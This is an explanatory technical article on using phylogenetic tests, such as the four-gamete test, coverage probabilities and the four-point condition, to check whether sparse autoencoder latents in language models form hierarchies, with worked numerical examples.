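# Testing whether language model features form hierarchies with phylogenetic methods

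## What a hierarchy of features is, and what phylogenetics offers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to interpret a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites the larger model's internal activity as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, and many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as words that begin with S or references to a court appeal. Researchers often describe the features as hierarchical, with "algebra" and "geometry" under "mathematics". Checking that description across all the features takes a statistic, since a well-chosen example only makes it plausible. Phylogenetics, the study of evolutionary trees, has suitable statistics because biologists need to know whether a single tree fits their data or whether lineages have merged as well as split. The same statistics work with SAE features in place of species, provided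 that "hierarchical" has a definite meaning.

### Activations, latents and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common working assumption that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each property the model represents. These properties are called features, and each feature's weight measures how strongly it is present. Directions may overlap, so a model can represent more features than the vector has numbers, and a single number need not correspond to any one feature.

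An SAE estimates the directions and the weights from activations alone, without labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the two equations, here with shorter symbols:

z = σ(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

The vector a is the model's activation, and â is the SAE's reconstruction of a. The list z is much longer than a and consists mostly of zeros; the function σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c so that â is close to a while few entries of z are nonzero. Each entry of z, together with its column in D, is a latent. The entry is the latent's activation on the token, and the column is its decoder direction. An SAE's latents make up its dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for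 Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as the direction (0, 1). The token "snow" then has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs "short" exactly from two active latents, as (1, 0) + (0, 1). A dictionary whose *short* latent has the decoder direction (1, 1) also reconstructs it exactly, using only that latent.

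The example also shows why "latent" and "feature" should not be used interchangeably. The model has the same two features in both cases, but the latents differ. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, warned that 30 million latents would not establish that 30 million features exist.

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace a broad latent in a narrower one. For instance, a "math" latent may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry.

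Feature absorption occurs when a general latent does not fire on tokens where a more specific latent fires and represents the general meaning as well as its own. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. They attribute this to training that favors having few active latents.

### Four meanings of "hierarchical"

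Calling features hierarchical can be a claim about when they activate. In the definition that Chanin and colleagues use, one feature is the parent of another if it fires every time the other fires. If "mathematics" is the parent of "algebra", the tokens on which the "algebra" feature fires are a subset of those on which the "mathematics" feature fires. Whether this holds does not depend on the features' directions.

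The claim that features form a hierarchy can also be geometric. In that case, the decoder directions of "algebra" and "geometry" are closer to each other than either is to "Paris", and the distances among all the latents match path lengths along the branches of some tree.

A separate claim is that wider dictionaries refine narrower ones. Each latent in the wide dictionary would then fall under one latent in the narrow dictionary, much as a detailed map subdivides the regions of a coarse one.

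The strongest claim is that some later step in the model's own computation depends on "mathematics" as such, whichever branch of mathematics the text is about. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from showing that a feature is statistically present in the activations to giving an account that predicts the model's behaviour under untried changes. Nested activations and tree-like directions are properties of what an SAE has recovered. To show that the model computes with a parent concept, a researcher has to intervene on that concept and observe the expected change in behaviour.

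Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two decoder directions does not constrain the similarity of the two activation patterns, even when the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. In an idealised example, two latents share a single direction, but one fires only on algebra tokens and the other only on geometry tokens. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible value, yet the latents never fire together. Conversely, two latents with perpendicular directions can always fire on the same tokens in the same proportion. Comparing their directions would treat them as unrelated, although their activation patterns are identical up to scale. A tree built from directions may therefore group a dictionary's latents quite differently from one built from activation patterns.

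Neither kind of similarity is enough to determine what the model does. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine shows that two latents contribute in similar directions, but not whether one changes the other. Two latents that each have a low cosine with a later latent can still activate it jointly. Suvorikova and colleagues compare how the model's output changes when each of two latents is removed. If the rest of the model acts as a linear map, the similarity of these changes equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine of the two directions after the map has transformed them. Perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect on the output. Latents that never fire together score zero on this measure however similar their effects are, so it also misses siblings.

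Refinement across widths is weak evidence for the other claims, because training can favour finer latents even where no finer features exist. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss for reconstruction error and activity than the best dictionary of two. Some newer SAEs have a hierarchy built in. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents. Shi and colleagues note that this nesting imposes a hierarchy without establishing that the model uses it. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges the latents in a tree. It argues that earlier definitions of a hierarchical pair are inadequate and proposes a stricter one, but acknowledges that its own trees still contain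 pairs that violate the new condition.

### Trees, stars and networks

Mathematicians who work on phylogenetics have an exact definition of a hierarchy. Steel (2018), in *Tracing evolutionary links between species*, starts from the observation of the taxonomist Carl Linnaeus that groups of living things are generally either nested or disjoint: cats and dogs do not overlap, and both fall within the mammals. A collection of groups is a hierarchy if every two groups A and B meet this condition, so that their overlap is A, or B, or empty. (For convenience the collection also includes the full set and each single item.)

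A tree is a connected graph without cycles. In a rooted tree, all branches lead away from one node, the root, and every other node has exactly one parent. The items under study are at the tips, and the tips below a given node form its cluster. Steel states the classical result that a collection of groups is a hierarchy if and only if it is the set of clusters of some rooted tree, and that this tree is unique. Checking whether groups are nested or disjoint is therefore the same as checking whether such a tree exists.

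A star is a tree in which every tip attaches directly to a single inner node. Its only groups are the full set and the single items. A test for hierarchy needs to check more than how well a tree fits, because latents that are all equally unlike one another fit a tree perfectly but have no meaningful hierarchy.

Some concepts belong under more than one parent. For example, among latents for "forged invoice", "deceptive flattery" and "heartfelt flattery", the first two form a deception group and the last two form a flattery group. The groups share "deceptive flattery", but neither contains the other, so by the result above no rooted tree has both as clusters. A tree that puts "deceptive flattery" under deception leaves it out of the flattery branch.

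A directed acyclic graph can represent both groups because a node may have several parents. It consists of nodes connected by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Every rooted tree is a directed acyclic graph. A network is reticulate if at least one node has more than one parent. For example, "deceptive flattery" has two parents if arrows lead to it from both "deception" and "flattery".

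Researchers who study SAEs do not all use "hierarchy" in Steel's sense. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) define a concept hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph. They deliberately allow a concept to have several parents because they think this is closer to how general and specific concepts relate. In their example, "tennis racket" comes under "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. The graph should place more specific concepts below more general ones, and siblings should have something in common. Separate requirements apply to activations, including that a parent should be active wherever a child is active. A dictionary could meet all these requirements and still fail every test for a tree, so failing those tests is evidence against a hierarchy in Steel's sense but not in this looser sense.

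Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that allowing each feature only one parent is too restrictive, and give an example from Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit, and their method assigns it three parents: one for appellate expressions, one for forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and one for the parties to litigation. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired. The child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was active. The three parents together therefore predict the child better than any one of them does. The example is suggestive, but the training procedure rewards the dictionary for supporting the relations in the graph, so the latents were not learned independently of the structure they illustrate.

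### Why biologists test for trees, and what carries over

A tree of species assumes that lineages split and never rejoin. *PhyloNet*, which introduces a software package, lists the main exceptions in nature: bacteria acquire much of their genetic diversity from distant relatives through horizontal gene transfer, viruses of different species recombine, and new species of plants, fish and frogs have arisen as hybrids. In each case a descendant inherits from more than one source. A program that builds trees will return a tree even for such data, so the output alone doesn't show that a tree was appropriate.

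But data can fit a tree poorly even if no lineages merged. Kong, Solís-Lemus and Tiley (2025), in *Phylogenetic networks empower biodiversity research*, discuss incomplete lineage sorting, in which old genetic variants persist through several splits and then survive or vanish at random in the descendants. The trees of individual genes then differ from the species tree even without hybridization. Similarly, latents can fit a tree poorly because a concept has two parents, or because of sampling noise or absorption.

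A network can still have a largely tree-shaped pattern. *Prokaryotic evolution and the tree of life are two different things* treats trees as special cases of networks, and argues that biologists who adopt networks need only give up the idea that tree patterns are the only possible ones. It is therefore more useful to measure how much the data conflict with a tree, and where, than to give a yes-or-no answer, which would leave out most of the information.

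The mathematics of groups and distances carries over to SAEs. The condition that groups be nested or disjoint can be checked for any sets, including sets of tokens. Distance-based methods need a table of how far apart the items are, and the arithmetic is the same for latents as for species.

Unlike a species tree, a tree of latents describes similarity or generality rather than descent, because latents have no known ancestors. Steel explains that the inner nodes of a species tree represent hypothetical ancestors and the root represents the most recent common ancestor. He mentions that the same methods are also applied to influenza strains and languages, but those descend from earlier forms too. The latents of one dictionary are learned together in a single training run, and a latent in a wide dictionary does not descend from a similar one in a separately trained narrow dictionary. The branch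 lengths in a tree of latents therefore do not measure time, and an inner node represents at most what the tips below it have in common.

The ancestors of living species are mostly gone, whereas the parent of "algebra" may be a latent in the dictionary. A tree built from distances puts "mathematics" at a tip beside its children, and most tree-building methods don't determine where the root is. Such a tree can group the three latents correctly without showing which one is general.

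The same caution applies to networks. Kong and colleagues distinguish explicit networks, which depict a history of splits and mergers, from implicit ones, which only summarise conflict in the data. They consider implicit networks unsuitable for reconstructing evolution but useful for a quick view of conflicting signals. *Applicability of several rooted phylogenetic network algorithms for representing the evolutionary history*, a study of the virus that causes COVID-19, warns against interpreting the cycles in a summary network as real events. Latents have no history to reconstruct, so a network of them serves only to give that quick view. A cycle in it marks conflicting similarities, and further checks are needed to tell whether they arise from a concept with two parents.

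### The order of work

The differences between the four claims, and between species and latents, suggest an order for the analysis:

1. Test whether activations are nested, by counting how often a candidate parent is active when its child is. This supplies the direction from general to specific that a tree of distances lacks.
2. Choose a distance, based on decoder directions, on activation patterns or on effects on the output. The choice decides which claim the later steps bear on.
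3. Score groups of four latents, called quartets, for their fit to a tree. Four tips allow only three fully branching unrooted trees and one star, while ten tips already allow about 34 million fully branching rooted trees, by Steel's count.
4. Build a tree and a network from the same distances, to find out which latents cause the conflict.
5. Compare the scores with those of data whose structure is known, including a true tree, a star and random directions.
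6. Correct for artefacts of the SAE. Splitting can add branches that the model does not have, and absorption can hide nesting that it does have.

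## Testing whether activations are nested

The claim that activations are nested is the simplest of the four to test. The test requires only a table of which latents fire on which tokens, without a distance measure or a tree-building program.

In this design, the tips of the tree are tokens, and the tokens on which each latent fires form a candidate group. Unlike tips, these groups can contain one another. Each token is a single occurrence in a text, because a latent may fire on "root" in an algebra textbook but not in a gardening guide.

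Biologists use the same kind of table, with species as rows and traits, which they call characters, as columns. A cell is 1 if the species has the character and 0 if it does not. For an SAE, the rows are tokens, the columns are latents, and a 1 means that the latent fires on that token.

### From pairs of latents to a tree

*Persistent Phylogeny* (Gusfield, 2015) defines a perfect phylogeny for such a table as a rooted tree with one tip for each row and one branch for each character. Each character switches from 0 to 1 on its branch and never switches back, so a species has exactly the characters on the path from the root to its tip. If an SAE's activations fit a perfect phylogeny, each latent fires on every token beyond its branch and on no others.

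According to the perfect phylogeny theorem, which Gusfield treats as well known, such a tree exists if and only if no two columns contain all three of the patterns 01, 10 and 11. Two latents therefore conflict if they fire together on some tokens and each also fires without the other on some tokens. If 11 is missing, the latents fire on disjoint groups of tokens, and if 01 or 10 is missing, one group lies inside the other. The theorem is Steel's result about nested and disjoint groups, stated so that a researcher can check it by counting.

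A conflict rules out a tree for a simple reason. If two latents fire on the same token, both of their branches lie on the single path from the root to that token. One branch comes after the other, so its latent can fire only where the earlier one does. Conversely, suppose that no two latents conflict. All the groups that contain a given latent's group overlap, so they must be nested in one another like a set of boxes. The smallest of them is the latent's parent, and joining every latent to its parent produces the tree. (Latents that fire on exactly the same tokens share a branch.)

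*On the uniqueness of the maximum parsimony tree* (2018) credits this result to Buneman, who showed in 1971 that any list of compatible splits, which are divisions of the items into two groups, corresponds to exactly one tree. Lam, Gusfield and Sridhar (2009), in *Generalizing the Splits Equivalence Theorem and Four Gamete Condition*, state it for two-state characters: a tree exists if and only if no pair of characters shows all four patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11. Geneticists call this the four-gamete test and use it to detect recombination, the mixing of genetic material from two sources. *Algorithms to estimate the lower bounds of recombination* describes how Hudson and Kaplan used it to find a minimum number of recombination events. Their count relies on the order of sites along a chromosome. Latents have no such order, so only the pair test applies to them.

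The pattern 00 matters only when the root is unknown. *A model-free method for genealogical inference without phasing* notes that the other three patterns are enough to establish a conflict if the ancestor is known to have had 00. For latents, the natural root is a state in which nothing fires, so the three-pattern test is the right one. The two tests disagree when the sample has no token on which neither latent fires. This can happen if a researcher keeps only tokens about mathematics and compares two broad latents that together cover all of them. Such a pair passes the four-gamete test even if the latents overlap. *The Binary Perfect Phylogeny with Persistent characters* (2011) warns that passing this test does not guarantee a rooted tree.

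Checking pairs is enough only because each latent is either on or off. Lam and colleagues cite a 1975 example by Fitch in which each character has three states and every pair of characters fits a tree, but the whole set does not. They prove that checking every set of three characters is enough for three states. A table with the entries "off", "weak" and "strong" would need this longer check, and Steel notes that the corresponding rule fails for four or more states. To keep some information about strength, a researcher can instead enter a latent twice, once for any activation and once for strong activations only. Each entry is still a group of tokens, so the pair test applies.

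### A worked example

Suppose that five latents fire as follows on eight tokens, two of which are French: *chien* (dog) and *fromage* (cheese).

| Token | Mathematics | Algebra | Geometry | Animals | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| polynomial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quadratic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hexagon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| theorem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *chien* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
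| *fromage* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five latents make ten pairs. These are the counts for three of them:

| Pair | Both fire | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, algebra | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Nested |
| Algebra, geometry | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Disjoint |
| Animals, French | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Conflict |

The other seven pairs are all nested or disjoint, so the latents fit on one tree if "French" is removed. Two latents branch from the root, "mathematics" and "animals". The mathematics branch contains the token "theorem" and two smaller branches, "algebra" with two tokens and "geometry" with one. The animals branch contains the tokens "horse" and *chien*. The tokens *fromage* and "Tuesday" attach directly to the root.

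A check from *Reconstruction of cell diversity and cell lineages from somatic mutations*, which builds trees of cells, shows why "French" does not fit. The researcher finds the lowest node with all of the latent's tokens below it. The latent fits the tree if it fires on every token below that node. The lowest node above both *chien* and *fromage* is the root, which has all eight tokens below it, but "French" fires on only those two.

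Whether two latents conflict depends on the sample. "Mathematics" and "French" are disjoint here only because the table has no French mathematical word. If the sample also included *théorème*, both latents would fire on it and they would conflict. Finding no conflicts in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none, because adding text can create conflicts but never remove them.

### Cross-cutting attributes

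The latents "animals" and "French" conflict even if both are perfectly accurate, because topic and language vary independently. Any large multilingual sample contains an English word for an animal, a French word for an animal and a French word for something else, and these three tokens are enough for a conflict. If a tree groups tokens by topic, the French words end up on different branches, and grouping by language separates the animal words in the same way.

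Any two latents that fire independently are also almost certain to conflict, given enough text. If each fires on 1% of tokens, then in a million tokens each fires about 10,000 times and they fire together about 100 times.

A whole dictionary is likely to include latents for language, topic, grammar and tone, so it will fail the test even if its topics are nested. This failure is not evidence about whether "algebra" falls under "mathematics". The test is informative only within a family of latents that could plausibly form a tree, such as the fields of mathematics or the kinds of animals. The researcher should choose the family before counting conflicts, for example from descriptions of the latents. Searching thousands of latents for a family that passes would almost always succeed, because rare latents that never fire together are all compatible.

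A family whose latents are all disjoint also passes the test, even though no latent is the parent of another, so it helps to report the numbers of nested, disjoint and conflicting pairs separately.

Within a well-chosen family, a conflict may reveal a concept with two parents, as "deception" and "flattery" would conflict over "deceptive flattery".

The conflict alone doesn't show what caused it, however. *Ongoing Recombination in SARS-CoV-2 Revealed through Genealogical Reconstruction* notes that in viruses, either recombination or the same mutation occurring twice can cause a failed four-gamete test. In latents, the conflict could come from noise, absorption, or a latent that responds to two unrelated things.

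### Allowing for noise

The strict test is too sensitive to noise for real activations, since one stray activation can turn a nested pair into a conflict. In one set of simulations, Gusfield generated 50 tables of 40 species and 100 characters on trees where each branch had a 10% chance of switching one character off again. None of the tables had a perfect phylogeny, although on average only about 33 of the 4,950 pairs of characters conflicted, or less than 1%.

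The share of conflicting pairs is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no result for the whole table. *Genomic evidence for a-α heterothallic and α-α unisexual mating and recombination*, a study of a fungus, reports this share and counts only sites where the rarer variant occurs at least twice. Latents need a similar minimum. A latent that fires on only one token cannot conflict with any other, because that token is either inside or outside the other latent's group. Including many such latents would make the conflict rate misleadingly low.

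For parents and children, the usual measure is the conditional firing probability, also called activation coverage:

P(parent fires | child fires) = (tokens on which both fire) / (tokens on which the child fires)

In the worked example, the probability that "mathematics" fires given that "algebra" fires is 2/2 = 1, and the reverse probability is 2/4 = 0.5. This asymmetry shows that "mathematics" is the more general latent. If both probabilities are close to 1, the latents are near-duplicates and neither is the parent. Both probabilities are 0 for disjoint latents and strictly between 0 and 1 for conflicting latents.

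Grandien and colleagues, who studied SAEs trained on images, accepted a parent if the probability was at least 0.9. *SiFit* (Zafar, Tzen and colleagues, 2017) models measurement errors in tumour cells in a way that helps to interpret such a threshold. In its model, α is the probability of recording a 1 where the truth is 0, and β is the probability of recording a 0 where the truth is 1. If a parent latent is inactive on 10% of the tokens where its feature is present (β = 0.1), and the child latent makes no errors, coverage will be about 0.9 even though the features are perfectly nested.

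False activations lower coverage more when the child is rare. Suppose the child's feature is present on 100 tokens in a million, and its latent also fires by mistake on one in 10,000 of the rest. About half of the latent's activations are then mistakes, and coverage by a rare parent falls to about one half. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but absorption stops a parent from firing on particular children.

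Coverage is also unreliable when it is estimated from few tokens. Grandien and colleagues discarded latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. Even with 20 samples, a parent with a true coverage of 0.86 has about a 5% chance of being active on all 20 of the child's samples. The uncertainty is probably larger for text, because neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent.

The test also needs a rule for when a latent counts as firing. Grandien and colleagues counted a latent as active if it was among the 64 strongest for that input and its activation was above zero. They then weighted each co-occurrence by the child's activation. For example, suppose a child has activations of 10, 8, 6, 0.5 and 0.5 on five tokens, and the parent fires only on the first three. The unweighted coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. The first three tokens account for 24 of the child's total activation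 of 25, so the weighted coverage is 0.96. Weighting reduces the effect of the child's weak activations, but a barely active parent still counts in full.

Tolerance is harder to apply to disjoint pairs, because a small overlap can mean independence. Two independent latents that each fire on 1% of tokens have a conditional probability of 0.01 in both directions. A rule that ignored overlaps below 5% would classify them as disjoint and could miss the conflict between "animals" and "French". It is better to compare the number of joint firings with the number expected by chance, which for these latents is about 100 in a million tokens. A much smaller number suggests that the latents are disjoint. If each latent fires on only one token in 10,000, the expected number in a million tokens is 0.01, so observing none is no evidence either way.

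Another approach measures how much of the table would have to change to fit a tree. Malikic, Rashidi Mehrabadi and colleagues (2019), in *PhISCS*, look for the set of corrections with the lowest total weight that makes a table of tumour mutations fit a tree. Their data has many missed mutations and few false ones, so the two kinds of correction can have different weights. The method can also drop a limited number of columns. In the worked example, changing one of the 40 entries is enough, such as setting "animals" on *chien* to 0. That entry was correct, though, so being able to fix a conflict with few changes doesn't prove that it was noise.

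### False parents and the reconstruction condition

Even perfect coverage does not establish that one concept falls under another. *Tree SAE* gives two counterexamples from SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Both come from the paper's own tree-shaped design, in which a latent can fire only if its assigned parent does.

One false parent is a latent that fires on 20% of the test tokens and has no apparent meaning. The paper calls it a "PCA feature" because its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the activations vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. It covers every activation of most of the sparser latents that have a clear meaning, so the coverage test makes it the parent of nearly everything. The paper attributes this to how often the latent fires, but a latent that fired independently on 20% of tokens would cover only about 20%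 of another latent's activations. Comparing coverage with chance would therefore not expose this false parent. Grandien and colleagues use a cruder filter, which removes any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary.

The other example is a latent for time, which fires mainly on words such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, one of its children is a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fires on these words, though only weakly. Raising its activation threshold might remove this false child, but could also remove true children on which a parent fires weakly. Taking activation strength into account doesn't always help, either. The paper compared four coverage-based scores for finding children, and the one that treated activations as on or off found the most pairs that met the paper's full definition of a hierarchy.

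That definition adds a reconstruction condition to coverage. For a parent p and a child c, the reconstruction score is

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

Here d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and d\* is the true direction of the child's concept in the model's activations. If all three have length 1, each product is a cosine similarity. Because the formula takes the minimum, the score is high only if both latents point partly along the child's concept, so that both help to reconstruct it.

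For example, let the parent's direction be (1, 0, 0), the child's (0, 1, 0) and the true direction of the child's concept (0.6, 0.8, 0). The products are 0.8 for the child and 0.6 for the parent, so the score is 0.6. An unrelated parent with direction (0, 0, 1) would reduce the score to 0.

The parent and child in this example are perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between them is 0 even though the pair scores well. *Tree SAE* finds that parents and children are also nearly perpendicular in trained SAEs. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine similarity between parent and child was 0.044 in one of the paper's own SAEs and 0.060 in a standard one. Comparing the parent and child decoder directions directly would therefore miss most such pairs.

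The true direction d\* is unknown, so the paper estimates it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find a direction that separates activations on tokens where the child fires from activations on all other tokens. The time latent's direction matches the probe for the political latent much less closely than it matches the probes for two children that do concern time. The "PCA feature" also matches the probes for its supposed children poorly.

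Reconstruction cannot replace coverage. The probe for a "Monday" latent matches a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" slightly better than it matches the time latent, so the prefix latent would be the better parent by reconstruction alone. A later paper, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), builds coverage into its artificial data by letting a child be active only when its parent is. It also cites the argument that coverage alone cannot establish a semantic hierarchy.

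The reconstruction condition assumes that the child's concept has a single direction and that the probe finds it. But the probe learns from the child latent's own activations, so if the latent misses some cases or fires on unrelated ones, the estimated direction will reflect those errors. The direction also depends on the comparison tokens. A probe that separates "algebra" from all other text can use whatever algebra shares with the rest of mathematics, but if it separates algebra only from geometry, it can't use what the two share, and "mathematics" would score lower as a parent.

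In its main comparison, *Tree SAE* applies the condition by requiring both the parent and the child to be among the five latents whose decoder directions best match the probe. The child takes one of these five places, so it can have at most four parents and more distant ancestors in total. In a wide dictionary, several near-duplicates of the child could fill the other places and exclude a true parent.

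## Choosing a distance between features

In the nesting test, the tips of the tree were tokens, and each latent was a group of tokens. From here on, the tips are latents, and the evidence for a tree is a table of the distances between them. One SAE yields many such tables, depending on how distance is defined. Two of these tables can lead to different trees, or one can fit a tree perfectly while the other fits none.

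A table fits a tree if, for some choice of branch lengths, every distance equals the length of the path between two tips. Four tips are enough to reveal a misfit. They form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances: AB + CD, AC + BD and AD + BC. Suppose the tree groups A with B and C with D, which biologists write as AB|CD. Every path from A or B to C or D crosses the inner branch, so AC + BD and AD + BC each include that branch twice, while AB + CD omits it. The rest of each sum is the same. The two largest sums are therefore equal, and the smallest one identifies the grouping. This is the four-point condition, and a table that meets it for every four items, repeats included, is a tree metric. On a star, all three sums are equal. (The quartet score, computed from the same three sums, measures how badly four items violate the condition.)

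### Three similarities

Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures of similarity between latents j and k. They first scale each decoder direction to length 1 and multiply the latent's activations by the direction's original length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Below, z_j is the activation of latent j on a token, d_j is its decoder direction, and E[ ] is an average over tokens.

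Decoder similarity: d_j · d_k

Activation similarity: E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²])

Causal similarity: E[e_j · e_k] / √(E[‖e_j‖²] E[‖e_k‖²]), where e_j = F(a − z_j d_j) − F(a)

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions, and it doesn't depend on any text. Activation similarity is the same calculation on two lists of activations. If one latent has the activations 3, 4, 0 and 0 on four tokens and another has 0, 4, 3 and 0, the products add up to 16 and the squares in each list add up to 25, so the similarity is 16/25, or 0.64. For causal similarity, F turns the model's activation a into an output, such as the scores the model uses to compute next-token probabilities. The vector e_j is the change in that output when a researcher removes latent j's contribution.

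All three measures are cosines, so each similarity s converts to a squared distance of 2 − 2s. This distance is 0 for identical latents, 2 for unrelated ones, and 4 for opposite ones. It never exceeds 2 for activations, because latents' activations are never negative.

Two constructions prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity are independent. In the first, the model's activation is always a multiple z of a single direction g. Two latents have the decoder direction g, but one fires when z is at most 2 and the other when z is greater than 2. Exactly one of them fires on each token, and it reconstructs the activation perfectly. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second construction, the activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Two latents both fire with strength z, one along g₁ and the other along g₂. Together they reconstruct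 the activation perfectly, but their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

One distance therefore can't settle the question, but the first construction, in which latents share a direction but activate on different tokens, is more likely in practice. Training favours few active latents, which discourages the second construction because a single latent along g₁ + g₂ would have the same effect. It doesn't discourage the first, which uses only one latent at a time.

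Causal similarity can differ from both. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two latents with the directions u + εv and u − εv (before scaling), where u and v are perpendicular and the output does not depend on u. With ε = 0.1, the cosine of the two directions is 0.98, but removing one latent changes the output in exactly the opposite direction to removing the other.

When the output is linear, causal similarity includes activation similarity as a factor, so it is 0 for latents that never fire together. If no two siblings in a family fire together, the family forms a star under both the activation and the causal distance, however the model uses them. To compare what the latents would do to the output, a researcher can drop the activation factor and use only the cosine between their directions after applying the linear map.

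### Why decoder distances need squaring

A natural way to model a hierarchy geometrically is to treat a specific concept as its parent plus an extra part. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write this as "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi | dog", where the last term is what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Suppose that all the extra parts in the tree are perpendicular to each other.

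The difference between two latents' directions is the sum of the extra parts on the way from their common ancestor down to one latent, minus the sum of those on the way down to the other. These parts are perpendicular to each other, and each branch on the path between the latents has one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the directions is therefore the sum of the parts' squared lengths. If we set each branch's length to the squared length of its part, squared distances equal path lengths, so they form a tree metric.

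*Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (Layer and Rhodes, 2016) uses this argument to explain an observation by de Vienne and colleagues, whose own proof had a gap. It also shows the reverse, that any tree with weighted branches can be represented by points in Euclidean space whose squared distances equal the path lengths. If the root is placed at the origin, the inner product of two points is the length of the path from the root that they share. *Total positivity in multivariate extremes* (2021) connects the same result to a standard model in biology, in which a trait drifts at random along the branches and two species resemble each other to the extent that they share a path from the root.

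Plain distances are the square roots of these path lengths, and square roots don't add up along a path. For example, take the tree AB|CD, and let the branches to A, B, C and D have squared lengths of 9, 1, 9 and 1 and the inner branch a squared length of 1. The following directions have this structure:

- A = (3, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 3, 0, 1)
- D = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

| Pairing | Squared distances | Sum | Plain distances | Sum |
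|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB + CD | 10 + 10 | 20 | 3.16 + 3.16 | 6.32 |
| AC + BD | 19 + 3 | 22 | 4.36 + 1.73 | 6.09 |
| AD + BC | 11 + 11 | 22 | 3.32 + 3.32 | 6.63 |

The squared distances meet the four-point condition and give the correct grouping, AB|CD. The plain distances violate it, and their smallest sum gives the wrong one, AC|BD. The square root shrinks long distances more than short ones, so the pairing with the largest and smallest squared distances (19 and 3) has the smallest plain sum. If all five branches had a squared length of 1, the plain sums would be 2.83, 3.46 and 3.46, and the grouping would be right. The error arises when some latents have moved much further from their parents than others, which seems likely in a dictionary that mixes broad and narrow concepts.

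The perpendicular model also limits how many latents can fit one tree exactly. Layer and Rhodes prove that n nodes of a tree need n − 1 dimensions if all branches have positive length. The activations of Gemma 2B, an older Google model than Gemma 2 2B, have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,049 of its latents could form an exact tree metric. A dictionary of 16,000 latents could not, however hierarchical the concepts were. An exact fit is therefore possible only for a smaller family of latents, and for a whole dictionary we can measure only how close the fit is.

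### The effect of unit length

The derivation needs each direction's original length, but SAE decoders usually have length 1. Suppose that "mathematics" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "algebra" is (1, 1, 0, 0), "geometry" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and an unrelated "Paris" latent is (0, 0, 0, 1). The children are longer than their parent because each adds a perpendicular part. These are the sums of squared distances before and after scaling every direction to length 1:

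| Pairing | Original length | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics–algebra + geometry–Paris | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.59 + 2 = 2.59 |
| Mathematics–geometry + algebra–Paris | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.59 + 2 = 2.59 |
| Mathematics–Paris + algebra–geometry | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With the original lengths, the three sums are equal because "mathematics" is at the node where the other three branches meet. Scaling moves the parent off the path between its children, so the two largest sums become 3 and 2.59, and a perfect hierarchy fails the test.

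Leaving out parents removes this failure, but not every distortion. For four tips on the tree AB|CD, the two largest sums stay equal after scaling if A and B had the same original length, if C and D did, or if the two groups share no part. Otherwise the scaled distances conflict slightly even though the hierarchy is perfect.

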